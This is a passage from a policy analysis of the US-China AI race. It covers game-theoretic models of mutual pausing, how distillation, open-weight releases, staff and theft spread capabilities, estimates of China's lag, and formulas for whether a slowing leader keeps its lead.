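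The game then becomes a stag hunt, named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers half a stag to a hare, but a hunter who expects the other to leave should go after the hare. Restraint can last without punishment, because neither country wants to be the first to break it. A mutual race can also last, because neither wants to pause alone.

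In a stag hunt, each government prefers to pause if the other does, so the obstacle is a lack of trust. If advancing alone carries a 38% risk, it is worth 2.3 to the government that advances and 0.42 to the one that waits. A government should then pause only if it is at least 74% sure that the other will too. Gan assumes that advancing alone is no more dangerous than racing, which limits the risk to 40%. Even at that limit, a government must be about 67% sure. Governments that take the danger seriously could therefore still race because each doubts the other.

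A different result follows if only the mutual race becomes more dangerous. The table compares the cases.

| | Both pause | Advance alone | Both advance | Wait while rival advances | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's values | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Lone advance has a 38% risk | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.42 | Stag hunt |
| Mutual race has a 60% risk | 2.5 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Chicken |

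In a game of chicken, each country wants to advance if the other will give way. With Gan's other values, the game becomes chicken once a mutual race carries a risk above about 53%. Gan finds the same reversal with the 80% risk that his simulation gives for a race. The leader would then rather keep waiting than answer a rival's secret advance, so its threat to resume development is not credible. Governments must therefore be persuaded that their own unopposed advance would be dangerous, as well as that a race would be terrible.

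The security dilemma explains how two countries can end up in a race that neither wanted. Gan, following the political scientist Robert Jervis, describes it as a situation in which one country's effort to protect itself provokes a response that leaves both worse off. For example, the US government sees its chip restrictions as protecting a lead that keeps the country safe, while the Chinese government sees them as an attempt to gain control over China's economy. China then has more reason to build its own chips and models quickly, which confirms American fears.

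AI makes this problem worse because its capabilities are hard to measure. Inspectors can count missiles, but outsiders know little about an unreleased model, and even good tests measure a model's abilities imprecisely. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect rivals to disagree about who is ahead (*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Each could prepare for the worst, or enter a conflict believing it would win.

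### Whether a lead would be decisive

The arms-race argument starts from the claim that leadership in AI decides who has power, and it depends heavily on that claim. In Gan's numbers, strategic control is worth four times as much as survival without it. If control were worth less than twice as much, and everything else stayed the same, a country would do better to pause whether or not its rival did.

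Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that very advanced AI might let a country dominate rivals who have today's models, but they doubt that it could dominate a rival only slightly behind. On an imagined scale of capability, a country at level 30 might overpower one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons, which factories need time to build. A rival that sees itself losing could sabotage the leader's data centres. It could also steal the leader's model, since no leading company can yet keep out a determined state.

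In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what it would mean to lead, and on which capabilities, by how much, and for how long a country would be ahead. He argues that manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter, and that someone who expects AI to make all of these irrelevant should explain why the United States would still control that AI.

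In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that a lead in AI disappears too quickly to justify permanently giving up safety. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should give up safety rules to win at AI. He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. His figures come from an index published in 2025, and later measurements show China still months behind. If rivals catch up quickly, a country gains little by racing, but a leader that slows down may not stay ahead for long either.

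Other critics ask how large a lead would be enough. Several people in Washington told Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, that the United States should tighten export controls and block distillation so that it would be further ahead and more comfortable with pacing. When Qian asked how far ahead was far enough, nobody had a clear answer. Qian concluded from the policies meant to slow China's progress that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better".

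Qian argues that the difficulty is partly that people treat many Chinese strengths as signs of a coming lead in frontier AI. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power cannot replace the advanced chips that China lacks. Some prominent researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China's surveillance data also helps little, because recent progress depends more on specialised training data, which Chinese companies still buy. People who see each of these strengths as a reason for fear will not feel safe with any lead on capability tests.

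This is a serious problem for Amodei's version of the argument. He says that the United States may use its lead to slow down, but unless he specifies how much of the lead it must keep, "get ahead first" can postpone a slowdown forever. Trump's version avoids this problem because he never promises to slow down. A supporter of Amodei could reply that nobody can name a figure because nobody knows how much time safety work will need. That is fair, but the same reply could justify delay even with a lead of two or five years.

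Recursive self-improvement gives supporters of racing their best answer to these doubts. If better AI speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could grow into a very large difference in capability. In the 18-month takeoff that Gan assumes, AI takes about 15 months to make the first half of its capability gains and only 3 to make the second half. If two countries follow this path three months apart, and the follower learns nothing from the leader, the gap between them by Gan's formula is about 4% of the total gain when the leader is three months in. When the leader finishes, the follower is only halfway, so a three-month lead may mean that one country has superhuman AI scientists and the other does not.

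A threshold based on today's lead would then make little sense, because the same number of months could be harmless one year and decisive the next. A rival's past success in catching up would not show that it could do so again. The example leaves out espionage and distillation, which would both narrow the gap, and Gan assumes the acceleration that widens it. But a government that thinks this acceleration is likely has good reason to fear even a short delay at the end.

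Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a country has a decisive advantage only if it still controls its AI. The faster the system improves, the less time its developers have to check it, so the months that offer the greatest advantage also carry the greatest risk of losing control. Gan makes the same assumption when he puts three-quarters of the danger in the second half of the capability scale, which development covers in those last three months. This doesn't refute the argument about small leads, but it changes why a country might want one. A government that believed both claims would want to be ahead at the end so that it could go slowly then, which is close to Aschenbrenner's plan.

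Rendall and his co-authors doubt that such a plan would work. China would have to watch the United States near a breakthrough without attacking, and then accept American terms. The plan also relies on the American government caring about safety once it is winning, and they see little sign of such concern in the Trump administration. Finally, an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power inside the United States.

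### Whether China would keep going

The second step assumes that the rival will not stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that the world was not yet in a race to AGI. Governments were investing little in frontier models, researchers still moved between rival companies and countries, and companies published many of their best models openly. A state that believed world domination was at stake would hardly allow this. More than a year later, Rendall and colleagues still find that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States created almost all of the story that China is racing. They also note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which is odd for a government in an arms race. For example, it allowed Nvidia to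 ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

Public evidence might not reveal a secret programme. More importantly, the arms-race argument can hold even if China is not racing, because a country that develops AI at an ordinary commercial pace can still overtake one that has stopped. These critics' evidence therefore counts against the claim that China is seeking domination, but it is less useful for judging whether Chinese companies would continue during an American slowdown.

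Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that China's decision whether to race depends partly on America's. A country that races convinces its rival that it must race too, and makes an agreement look hopeless. The belief that China will never stop could therefore help cause the race. They do not say what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless. They consider such certainty unrealistic, because governments can influence one another through cooperation and deterrence.

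The September exchange only partly fits this account. China's officials treated the American proposals as hostile, as the security dilemma would predict, but they were responding to a plan that combined a slowdown with tighter chip controls. We can't infer from their reaction how they would answer an offer of mutual restraint without those controls.

### What the race itself costs

Another weakness is that the three steps leave out the danger of racing. Rendall and his co-authors name three ways a country could lose by racing. Its rival might win, the race might start a war, or both countries might lose control of their AI.

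A government might start a war rather than accept permanent domination by a rival. This is open to doubt, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons. But a state might take the risk if it saw its rival's AI begin to improve itself rapidly. Less dramatic changes could also be dangerous. If AI seemed able to find submarines and mobile missile launchers, a government might launch early in a crisis for fear of losing its ability to retaliate, even if that fear were unfounded.

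Racing also makes safety research less useful. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Tests for dangerous capabilities lose much of their value, because a company that cannot risk stopping will carry on whatever the tests find. Supporters of racing reply that alignment research needs powerful models to study, so slowing model development also slows the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this may be partly right, but point out that alignment would not by itself prevent a war, stop a tyrant from using an aligned system, or keep people from gradually handing power to machines. Those problems need laws and negotiations, which faster AI cannot speed up very much.

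They use these dangers to revise the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. Initially, a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both countries hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. They lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1 because of the added risks, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because they doubt that a lead would be decisive. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, since a country whose rival pauses now gets 3 whether it races or pauses.

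These payoffs support a weaker conclusion than Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's prose suggests. If the rival races, a country gets 1 by racing and 0 by waiting. Racing is never worse and sometimes better, so a government with the slightest doubt about its rival would still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to consider only the order of the payoffs, but that order causes the problem. For restraint to be the better choice, either racing alone must be worth less than mutual restraint, as it is above the 34% threshold in Gan's formula, or a mutual race must be worse than waiting. They mention the second possibility, since human extinction may be worse than domination by a rival, but leave it out of their numbers.

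Much of the disagreement between Trump and these critics is therefore about how much power a lead would bring and how likely the winner's own AI is to cause a catastrophe, rather than about facts concerning China.

### Whether restraint gives up the lead

The last step, that a country loses its lead if it restrains itself, holds only if rules slow the country down enough to matter. Abiri argues that much regulation does not, because clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment. He says environmental standards helped to create Tesla and BYD without destroying the car industry. This is a good answer to someone who opposes every safety rule because of competition with China, but it does not help the case for pacing, since a pacing rule works only if it slows development.

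Defenders of pacing must show that a country can slow down and stay ahead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States can, because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. ChinaTalk reaches a similar conclusion, partly because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. If they do, slowing American development also slows Chinese development, and the American lead depends on how capabilities spread from the United States to China.

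## How AI capabilities cross borders and how far followers lag

AI capabilities spread from one country to another through six main channels. A company can train its model on a foreign model's answers, download a model that its developer has published, read research papers, hire people who did the work, buy training data from the suppliers that foreign developers use, or steal a model. The company still has to supply whatever the channel doesn't provide, usually compute. Chinese companies get some of their compute by smuggling chips and renting data centres abroad.

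### Distillation

In distillation, a model in training (the student) learns from text generated by a stronger model (the teacher), without access to the teacher's parameters. The term originally meant that the student also learned the probability the teacher assigned to each possible next word. Companies that sell access to their models don't reveal these probabilities, so Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that "synthetic data" is a better name for today's practice.

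The answers can help at several stages of training. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes four uses. A stronger model can write new examples for the student, show its reasoning step by step, remove errors from existing data, or grade the student's own attempts. Grading matters because companies now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for solving problems. A simple program can check a sum, but it takes a capable model to judge whether a student has translated a large program into another programming language without losing a feature.

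Reinforcement learning is expensive. American companies use more than half of their compute for it and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A company that distils their models can learn from the successful solutions without repeating all the failed attempts.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained a small model on 800,000 examples produced by its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, Hindustan Times reports. A foreign company training on another company's model might not gain as much, because DeepSeek could see everything its own model wrote, including the reasoning. The figure also covers only one skill, which is easy to mark.

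A student model's size also limits how much it gains. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek's R1 model with students of different sizes. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. A company that wants most of a frontier model's skills therefore needs a large student and the chips to train and run it.

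OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reported in early 2026 that outsiders were distilling their models. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, cited all three accounts in Senate testimony that April. The table gives volumes that Google and Anthropic disclosed, as CNAS, Interconnects, Hindustan Times and ChinaTalk report them. An exchange is one request and the model's answer.

| Disclosure | Developer accused | Exchanges | Main targets |
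|---|---|---|---|
| Google, early 2026 | Not named | Over 100,000 | Reasoning |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer vision |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Five companies | Over 180 million, with Alibaba responsible for 151 million | Software engineering and long tasks, in Alibaba's case |

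These counts cover only what the companies detected and chose to disclose, and the companies have a commercial interest in stopping the practice. Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) correctly describes distillation as a widely accepted technique in the industry. American companies routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones, but the dispute is about copying a competitor's model without permission.

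Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. By comparison, the fine-tuning dataset for Olmo 3, an American open model he helped build, had 20 billion tokens. He thought the two companies had enough data to improve their models meaningfully, but that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference.

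Developers can start collecting a new model's answers almost as soon as it is released. CNAS reports that when Anthropic released a model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to the new model within 24 hours. Turning the answers into a competitive model takes much longer. Chinese equivalents tend to arrive four to six months after a new American model, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*.

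Part of the delay comes from research. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that the student's abilities depend on how many answers its developer can obtain and how much compute the developer has for training. But Interconnects describes cases in which a teacher's answers unexpectedly made the student worse. Reinforcement learning requires further compute because the student has to learn from its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the compute, and another model cannot do it for the student.

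In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made distillation harder by closing a gap, discovered in August, that had exposed their models' hidden reasoning, and by improving their detection of copying. Anthropic also began to charge for requests that its model flags as distillation and refuses. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic says the new measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99% and may cost it 5–7% of its revenue. According to ChinaTalk, OpenAI reports that its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

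Anthropic expects distillers to find ways round these defences. The defences also protect some skills better than others. If a model solves a mathematics problem whose answer is a single number, hiding the reasoning hides nearly everything a student model could learn from. But a programmer who pays for code has to receive the code, and can usually see the steps the model took to write and test it. Coding was the main target of the largest campaigns and is also the skill that contributes most directly to automated AI research.

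### Open-weight models

A company that publishes a model's weights gives away the finished model. Recipients can skip the original training, but they still need hardware to run the model, and the largest models need a lot. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for running it lists 64 or more AI chips. Developers also keep much of their knowledge to themselves, so recipients learn less about how to build the next model. Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases, and none included a full account of the training data.

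Most of the best open-weight models are now Chinese, so open-weight releases spread at least as much capability out of China as into it. Once a Chinese developer has distilled a skill from an American model and published the weights of its own model, other developers can freely distil that published model, as CNAS notes.

DeepSeek's R1 shows how quickly a new kind of model can become available to everyone. It appeared in January 2025, four months after OpenAI announced o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, but DeepSeek let users read R1's in full and published the model's weights. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones. A country with no frontier company can therefore run models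 only a few months behind the best, if it has the chips.

This depends on companies continuing to publish. Meta's chief executive argued for open models in 2024, but the company later moved towards closed ones, and Alibaba has shown signs of doing the same. Baidu moved towards open models after R1, according to Epoch AI.

### Research, staff and shared suppliers

American companies used to publish far more of their methods. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, notes that OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture, training and data in detail in 2020, and that Google published research in 2022 on how capabilities grow with compute. Companies now disclose little, but Fist and colleagues think that most frontier companies in both countries probably know the general science, and that only the newest breakthroughs are still secret.

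A rival can also learn from knowing that something works. After OpenAI released o1, several companies built reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. ChatGPT seems to have had a similar effect. A source familiar with the matter told AI Under Heaven that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars.

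Copying an idea still takes time and experiments. Epoch AI points out that even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader moved further ahead. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so borrowing ideas has not removed their need for research. American companies can also borrow from Chinese ones, by reading about DeepSeek's more efficient methods and using them on far more chips.

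Researchers who change employers bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which promising ideas failed. The new employer can benefit immediately, but it needs compute to apply what it learns. Epoch AI doubts that such moves favour companies with few chips, because richer companies also recruit from them and pay more. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

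Most of the leading Chinese-born researchers who were already in the United States have stayed there but, according to SAN's *The US is winning the AI race*, the number of AI researchers and engineers moving to the country has fallen by 89% since 2017. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and a growing share of them stay there to work, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Graduates who never leave China bring no American secrets, but they help Chinese companies do original work and make better use of what they copy.

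Followers can also benefit from sharing suppliers with frontier companies. Specialist companies sell datasets and reinforcement learning environments, which give a model tasks to practice on and a way to check its work. According to ChinaTalk, frontier companies pay a premium for the newest ones, and suppliers often sell them more widely and far more cheaply some months later. A company that waits can therefore save money on data, though it must still run the training itself. China has fewer strong suppliers of its own, which CNAS takes as a sign that Chinese companies may rely on distillation instead.

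### Theft

Stealing a model's weights would have much the same effect as an open-weight release without the developer's consent. The thieves would need chips to run the model but would not have to train it. The Institute for Progress (IFP) warned in August 2026 that AI companies cannot yet stop well-resourced, state-backed thieves. A model that could fully automate AI research would be an especially attractive target because thieves could use it to improve their own models.

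IFP presents theft as a danger to the American lead and does not use it to explain China's progress so far. A successful theft would make past measurements of the lag a poor guide, because a rival could gain many months of progress at once.

### How researchers measure the lag

Most estimates describe the raw lead, which researchers can work out from past results. Catch-up time is a forecast that depends on assumptions about future compute, talent and the help that AI gives to research, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

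Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Researchers can use it to measure how long Chinese models take to match an American model's score. For example, the March 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.0, and Alibaba's Qwen3 passed it about four months later, in July, with 145.3. Epoch AI finds that the gap has averaged seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14.

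Other researchers use different tests or models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, compared Chinese open-weight models with older closed ones, according to NDTV. Dagens PS's *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in* reports that the institute's tests covered finding security flaws, analysing encryption and carrying out cyberattacks. Mozilla compared models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Havard Tveit Ihle, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, compared public tests, whose questions anyone can read, with private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*.

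The lowest estimate of the lag came after the release of Kimi K3 in July 2026, when Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, said China had caught up at the frontier, according to Xataka's *China ha alcanzado a EEUU en IA de frontera*. By late November the gap appeared to be growing again, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The table lists the main figures.

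| Source of the figure | Date | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | Chinese and American models on many tests | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Tveit Ihle, in Hindustan Times | First half of 2026 | Chinese and American models on public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| Tveit Ihle, in Hindustan Times | First half of 2026 | The same on private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, in NDTV | Summer 2026 | Chinese open-weight and closed frontier models on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
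| Fedasiuk, in Xataka | July 2026 | Kimi K3 and the newest American models | A few weeks |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models by length of task | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, in Tom's Hardware | November 2026 | Zhipu's GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| 80,000 Hours | December 2026 | Chinese and American models on dozens of tests | 6.5 months |

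Much of the disagreement about the lag comes from the choice of test. Tveit Ihle thinks that Chinese companies, perhaps without realising it, "teach to the test". Their models do well on familiar public questions, but the American lead nearly doubles on private tests, whose questions are new to the models. An American government study in May found a similar gap. The gap also varies by skill. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat every American model in a ranking of website design, but that a joint American and British assessment found it significantly weaker than the newest American models at cyber tasks.

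Estimates of the lag also differ because of release dates. Suppose an American company reaches a certain level in January and a Chinese company matches it in June, a lag of five months. If the Chinese company releases nothing more by the end of August, the lag rises to almost eight months, even if its researchers have worked at the same speed throughout. An estimate made just after a major Chinese release will therefore be low, as Fedasiuk's was, and one made after a major American release may be high.

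A gap in scores does not convert directly into a lag in months. Epoch AI puts open-weight models four months behind the frontier, which corresponds to a gap of 8 points on its index. It also reports that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take nearly seven months. The two figures can differ because the frontier rises in jumps. A much stronger new model adds many points to the gap on the day of its release, but hardly changes how long ago the frontier passed the follower's current score.

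Short trends can also mislead. Mozilla calculated in September that the length of task open-weight models could complete was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends had continued, open models would have caught up in about eleven months. The best open model was then three points behind the closed leader on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the research firm Artificial Analysis. By late November, the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 and the closed model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in between, so the September and November scores are not directly comparable, but American companies had also released much stronger models. Epoch AI also changed the statistical method behind its own index in November, according to its *Our latest work*.

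All these comparisons use models that the public can test. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months, as Anthropic did with Mythos, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead for this reason. At the end of 2026, six to seven months is a reasonable estimate of the lag for public models, and eight or nine months is more likely when internal models are included.

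### How far behind China would be without American models

The measured lag already reflects whatever Chinese companies gain from American work. The Institute for Progress estimated how large the lag would be without those gains, starting from compute. According to ChinaTalk's account of the estimate, the leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even including what Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, this should put the American companies about 13 months ahead. From limited evidence, including DeepSeek's experiments, the institute estimated that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. That leaves a lag of 6.5 months, which is close to the measured one.

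A simple formula helps to test these numbers. Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Suppose both countries have equally efficient software, and effective compute in each grows by a factor of g every year. A country with 1/k of the leader's compute will then be behind by

12 × log(k) / log(g) months

A 16-fold advantage equals a 13-month lead if effective compute grows about 13-fold a year. If distillation gives the follower the benefit of four times its actual compute, the gap shrinks from 16-fold to fourfold. This halves the lag, because at a steady growth rate, fourfold growth takes half as long as 16-fold growth. The institute's estimate therefore implies that distillation is worth a fourfold increase in compute.

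That is plausible. Epoch AI concludes from several weak pieces of evidence that distillation could make a company's compute go several times further across a broad range of skills, though probably not ten times. In the formula, a threefold gain recovers about five months and a sixfold gain about eight, so moderate errors in this number don't change the result much.

The 13-month figure is less certain. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years, so a 16-fold advantage would mean a lead of 14 to 29 months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests a smaller gap. It projects that the compute needed to match an existing model will fall about 20-fold over the next year. At that rate, a company with a sixteenth of the leader's compute would reach the leader's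 present level in about 11 months even if it got no new chips, and sooner if it did. But part of this fall may come from distillation, since a student model's training compute does not include the compute its teacher model used.

IFP gave different figures in its own August report. It put the country-wide American compute advantage at about tenfold and the lead at about eight months, and used an American industry estimate that countering distillation could add roughly seven more. Saif Khan, who worked on that report, also told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. These estimates agree about the size of the effect, but they are not three independent measurements, because they come from a small group of people and partly from an industry that wants protection.

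Lambert is more doubtful. In February he wrote that distillation was not a crucial factor in what Chinese companies achieve in the later stages of training, and that its effect would be hard to express in months. He noted that the companies have excellent systems for reinforcement learning, which they need however much they distill. He also argued that a student model can overtake its teacher, and wrote that Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model was once better than its larger Opus model largely because Anthropic had distilled Opus so well. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, agrees that answers from American models give a model a very useful start in reasoning, but denies that they are the main source of Chinese progress.

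The disclosures since February weaken the part of Lambert's case that depends on volume, because Alibaba's campaign was more than ten times the size of the largest one he knew about. His argument about reinforcement learning does not depend on volume. It conflicts directly with IFP's view that distillers use very little of their own compute and benefit from the reinforcement learning that American companies have paid for. Both could be partly right, because a student model that starts with a good imitation of its teacher will solve more problems during its own reinforcement learning and so learn faster, but it still needs that training.

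China's steady lag of a few months has two possible explanations. America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that the lag is too regular to result from independent innovation, and that it reflects the time needed to distil a new American model and release a Chinese one. Epoch AI attributes the steady lag to a fairly steady gap in compute. The pattern alone cannot show which explanation is right, because a company that always had a tenth of the leader's compute could also stay the same number of months behind without copying anything.

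Original Chinese research is easier to document. DeepSeek developed a method called multi-head latent attention, which reduces the cost of running large models. Moonshot says two changes to the way information passes through Kimi K3 make it about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning compute and data into capability, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*. Companies that can do this kind of research would keep improving without American models. But the efficiency gains do not remove their disadvantage in chips, especially since American companies can copy the methods.

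In July 2026 Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's owner ByteDance, told staff to stop distilling other companies' models, because copying could bring ByteDance closer to the frontier but would hardly let it overtake the leaders. He acknowledged that the company was falling behind as a result, according to Hindustan Times. This suggests that distillation helps even a company with plenty of money and talent, though it doesn't show how many months distillation takes off the lag. ByteDance may also have stopped to avoid trouble with the White House.

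A proper experiment would involve training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the American data. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and that each attempt would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The autumn defences may provide the next best evidence. If distillation makes up for half of the capability China would otherwise lose to its shortage of compute, and the defences hold, the lag should grow over the following months.

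The late November figures are too early to confirm this, because models on sale by then had probably been trained on answers collected before the defences took effect. Tom's Hardware reports that the lag could reach nine months, but the United States had also tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and Zhipu had reportedly delayed releases because it was short of chips. So even a clear increase in the lag would be hard to attribute to the loss of American answers alone.

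## Whether a country that slows down loses its lead

Opponents of a slowdown often say that China would overtake the United States if American companies eased off. Some of the same people say that Chinese companies owe their progress to copying American models. *America First* points out that these two claims are in tension. If a follower depends on the leader for part of its progress, it will slow down when the leader does. The leader then has more time than its lead alone suggests, and how much more depends on what the follower could do on its own.

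### How a follower slows with the leader

In his paper on agreements between rival countries, Gan splits the follower's progress into its own research, which continues whatever the leader does, and diffusion, which is everything the follower learns from the leader through any channel. He assumes that diffusion closes a fixed share of the capability gap each month, so the further behind the follower is, the more it gains from diffusion.

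Suppose the leader halts. Call the gap G, the follower's own research speed a, and the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month δ. The gap then shrinks each month by

a + δG

Own research closes the same amount every month, while diffusion closes less and less. If the gap was G₀ when the leader halted, t months later it is

G = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower catches up when this reaches zero, which happens after

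T = ln(1 + u) / δ months, where u = δG₀ / a

Here u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt. If the follower was keeping pace until then, both countries were moving at a speed of a + δG₀, and the raw lead was G₀ / (a + δG₀) months. Dividing the catch-up time by the raw lead gives

(1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

With no diffusion, this ratio is 1, so a follower six months behind catches up in six months. The ratio rises as the follower depends more on the leader.

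The AI Futures Project suggests a raw lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about 12 months. If the raw lead is six months, the ratio is 2 and u is about 3.9. Diffusion then supplies about 80% of the follower's progress (3.9 of every 4.9 units), and the follower's own research supplies the rest. The table applies the formula to this case, with the gap measured in months of progress at the leader's full speed.

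| Months since the leader halted | Remaining gap | Follower's speed, compared with before the halt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 100% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 67% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 45% |
| 9 | 0.7 | 30% |
| 12 | 0 | 20% |

The follower closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months. It needs another six months to close the rest, because by then it has little left to copy.

### How slowly a leader can go

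A leader that slows down without stopping keeps adding to the gap. If it moves at speed ν, the gap settles at

(ν − a) / δ

This is never negative as long as ν is at least as large as a, so the follower never overtakes if the leader moves at least as fast as the follower could on its own. In the example, that minimum is about 20% of full speed.

If the leader slows to half speed, the gap shrinks from 6 months of full-speed progress to about 2.2 and stays there, and the follower ends up moving at half speed too. In the example at the start, by contrast, Country B drew level with Country A after 18 months because its speed did not depend on A's. The leader's catch-up time still drops from 12 months to just under seven, so it could no longer halt for long without losing its lead. The raw lead would understate this loss, falling only to about four and a half months, because the leader itself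 now takes longer to cover the same distance.

A leader moving at a tenth of full speed would be below the threshold, and the follower would pass it after about 16 months.

Gan's full model adds growing compute and AI that speeds up research. When the model is fitted to the same six and 12 months, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress, and the leader can keep its lead indefinitely by putting only 0.86% of its compute into research. This allows an extreme slowdown, but at the 0.06% that companies would choose under a common rule if they had no foreign rival, the follower overtakes the leader after about 13.6 months.

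The 0.86% is so low because the follower in the model is very weak. At the same capability level, its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's full speed. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so 13% of the speed corresponds to 1.7% of the compute. The Institute for Progress and Parrack estimate that China has more than that, roughly 6% to 11% of America's compute.

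The next table shows how much this matters. Gan calculates the diffusion shares, research speeds and catch-up times for a follower that starts six months behind. The compute figures and the last column follow from his square-root rule, assuming the follower spends half its compute on research.

| Diffusion's share of the follower's progress | Follower's own research speed, compared with the leader's | Follower's compute, compared with the leader's | Catch-up time | Lowest research share that keeps the lead |
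|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 13% | 1.7% | 12.0 months | 0.86% |
| 61% | 27% | 7% | 9.1 months | 3.6% |
| 41% | 42% | 18% | 7.6 months | 9% |
| 0% | 71% | 50% | 6.0 months | 25% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 4.4 months | 50% |

To stay ahead, the leader must spend at least as much compute on research as the follower does. The last column shows the smallest share of the leader's compute that meets this condition. It is about 3% if China has a sixteenth of America's compute, and between 5% and 6% if China has a ninth. With a ninth, China would take eight or nine months to catch up, which is still longer than the raw lead but leaves much less room than 12 months would.

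### Safety laws

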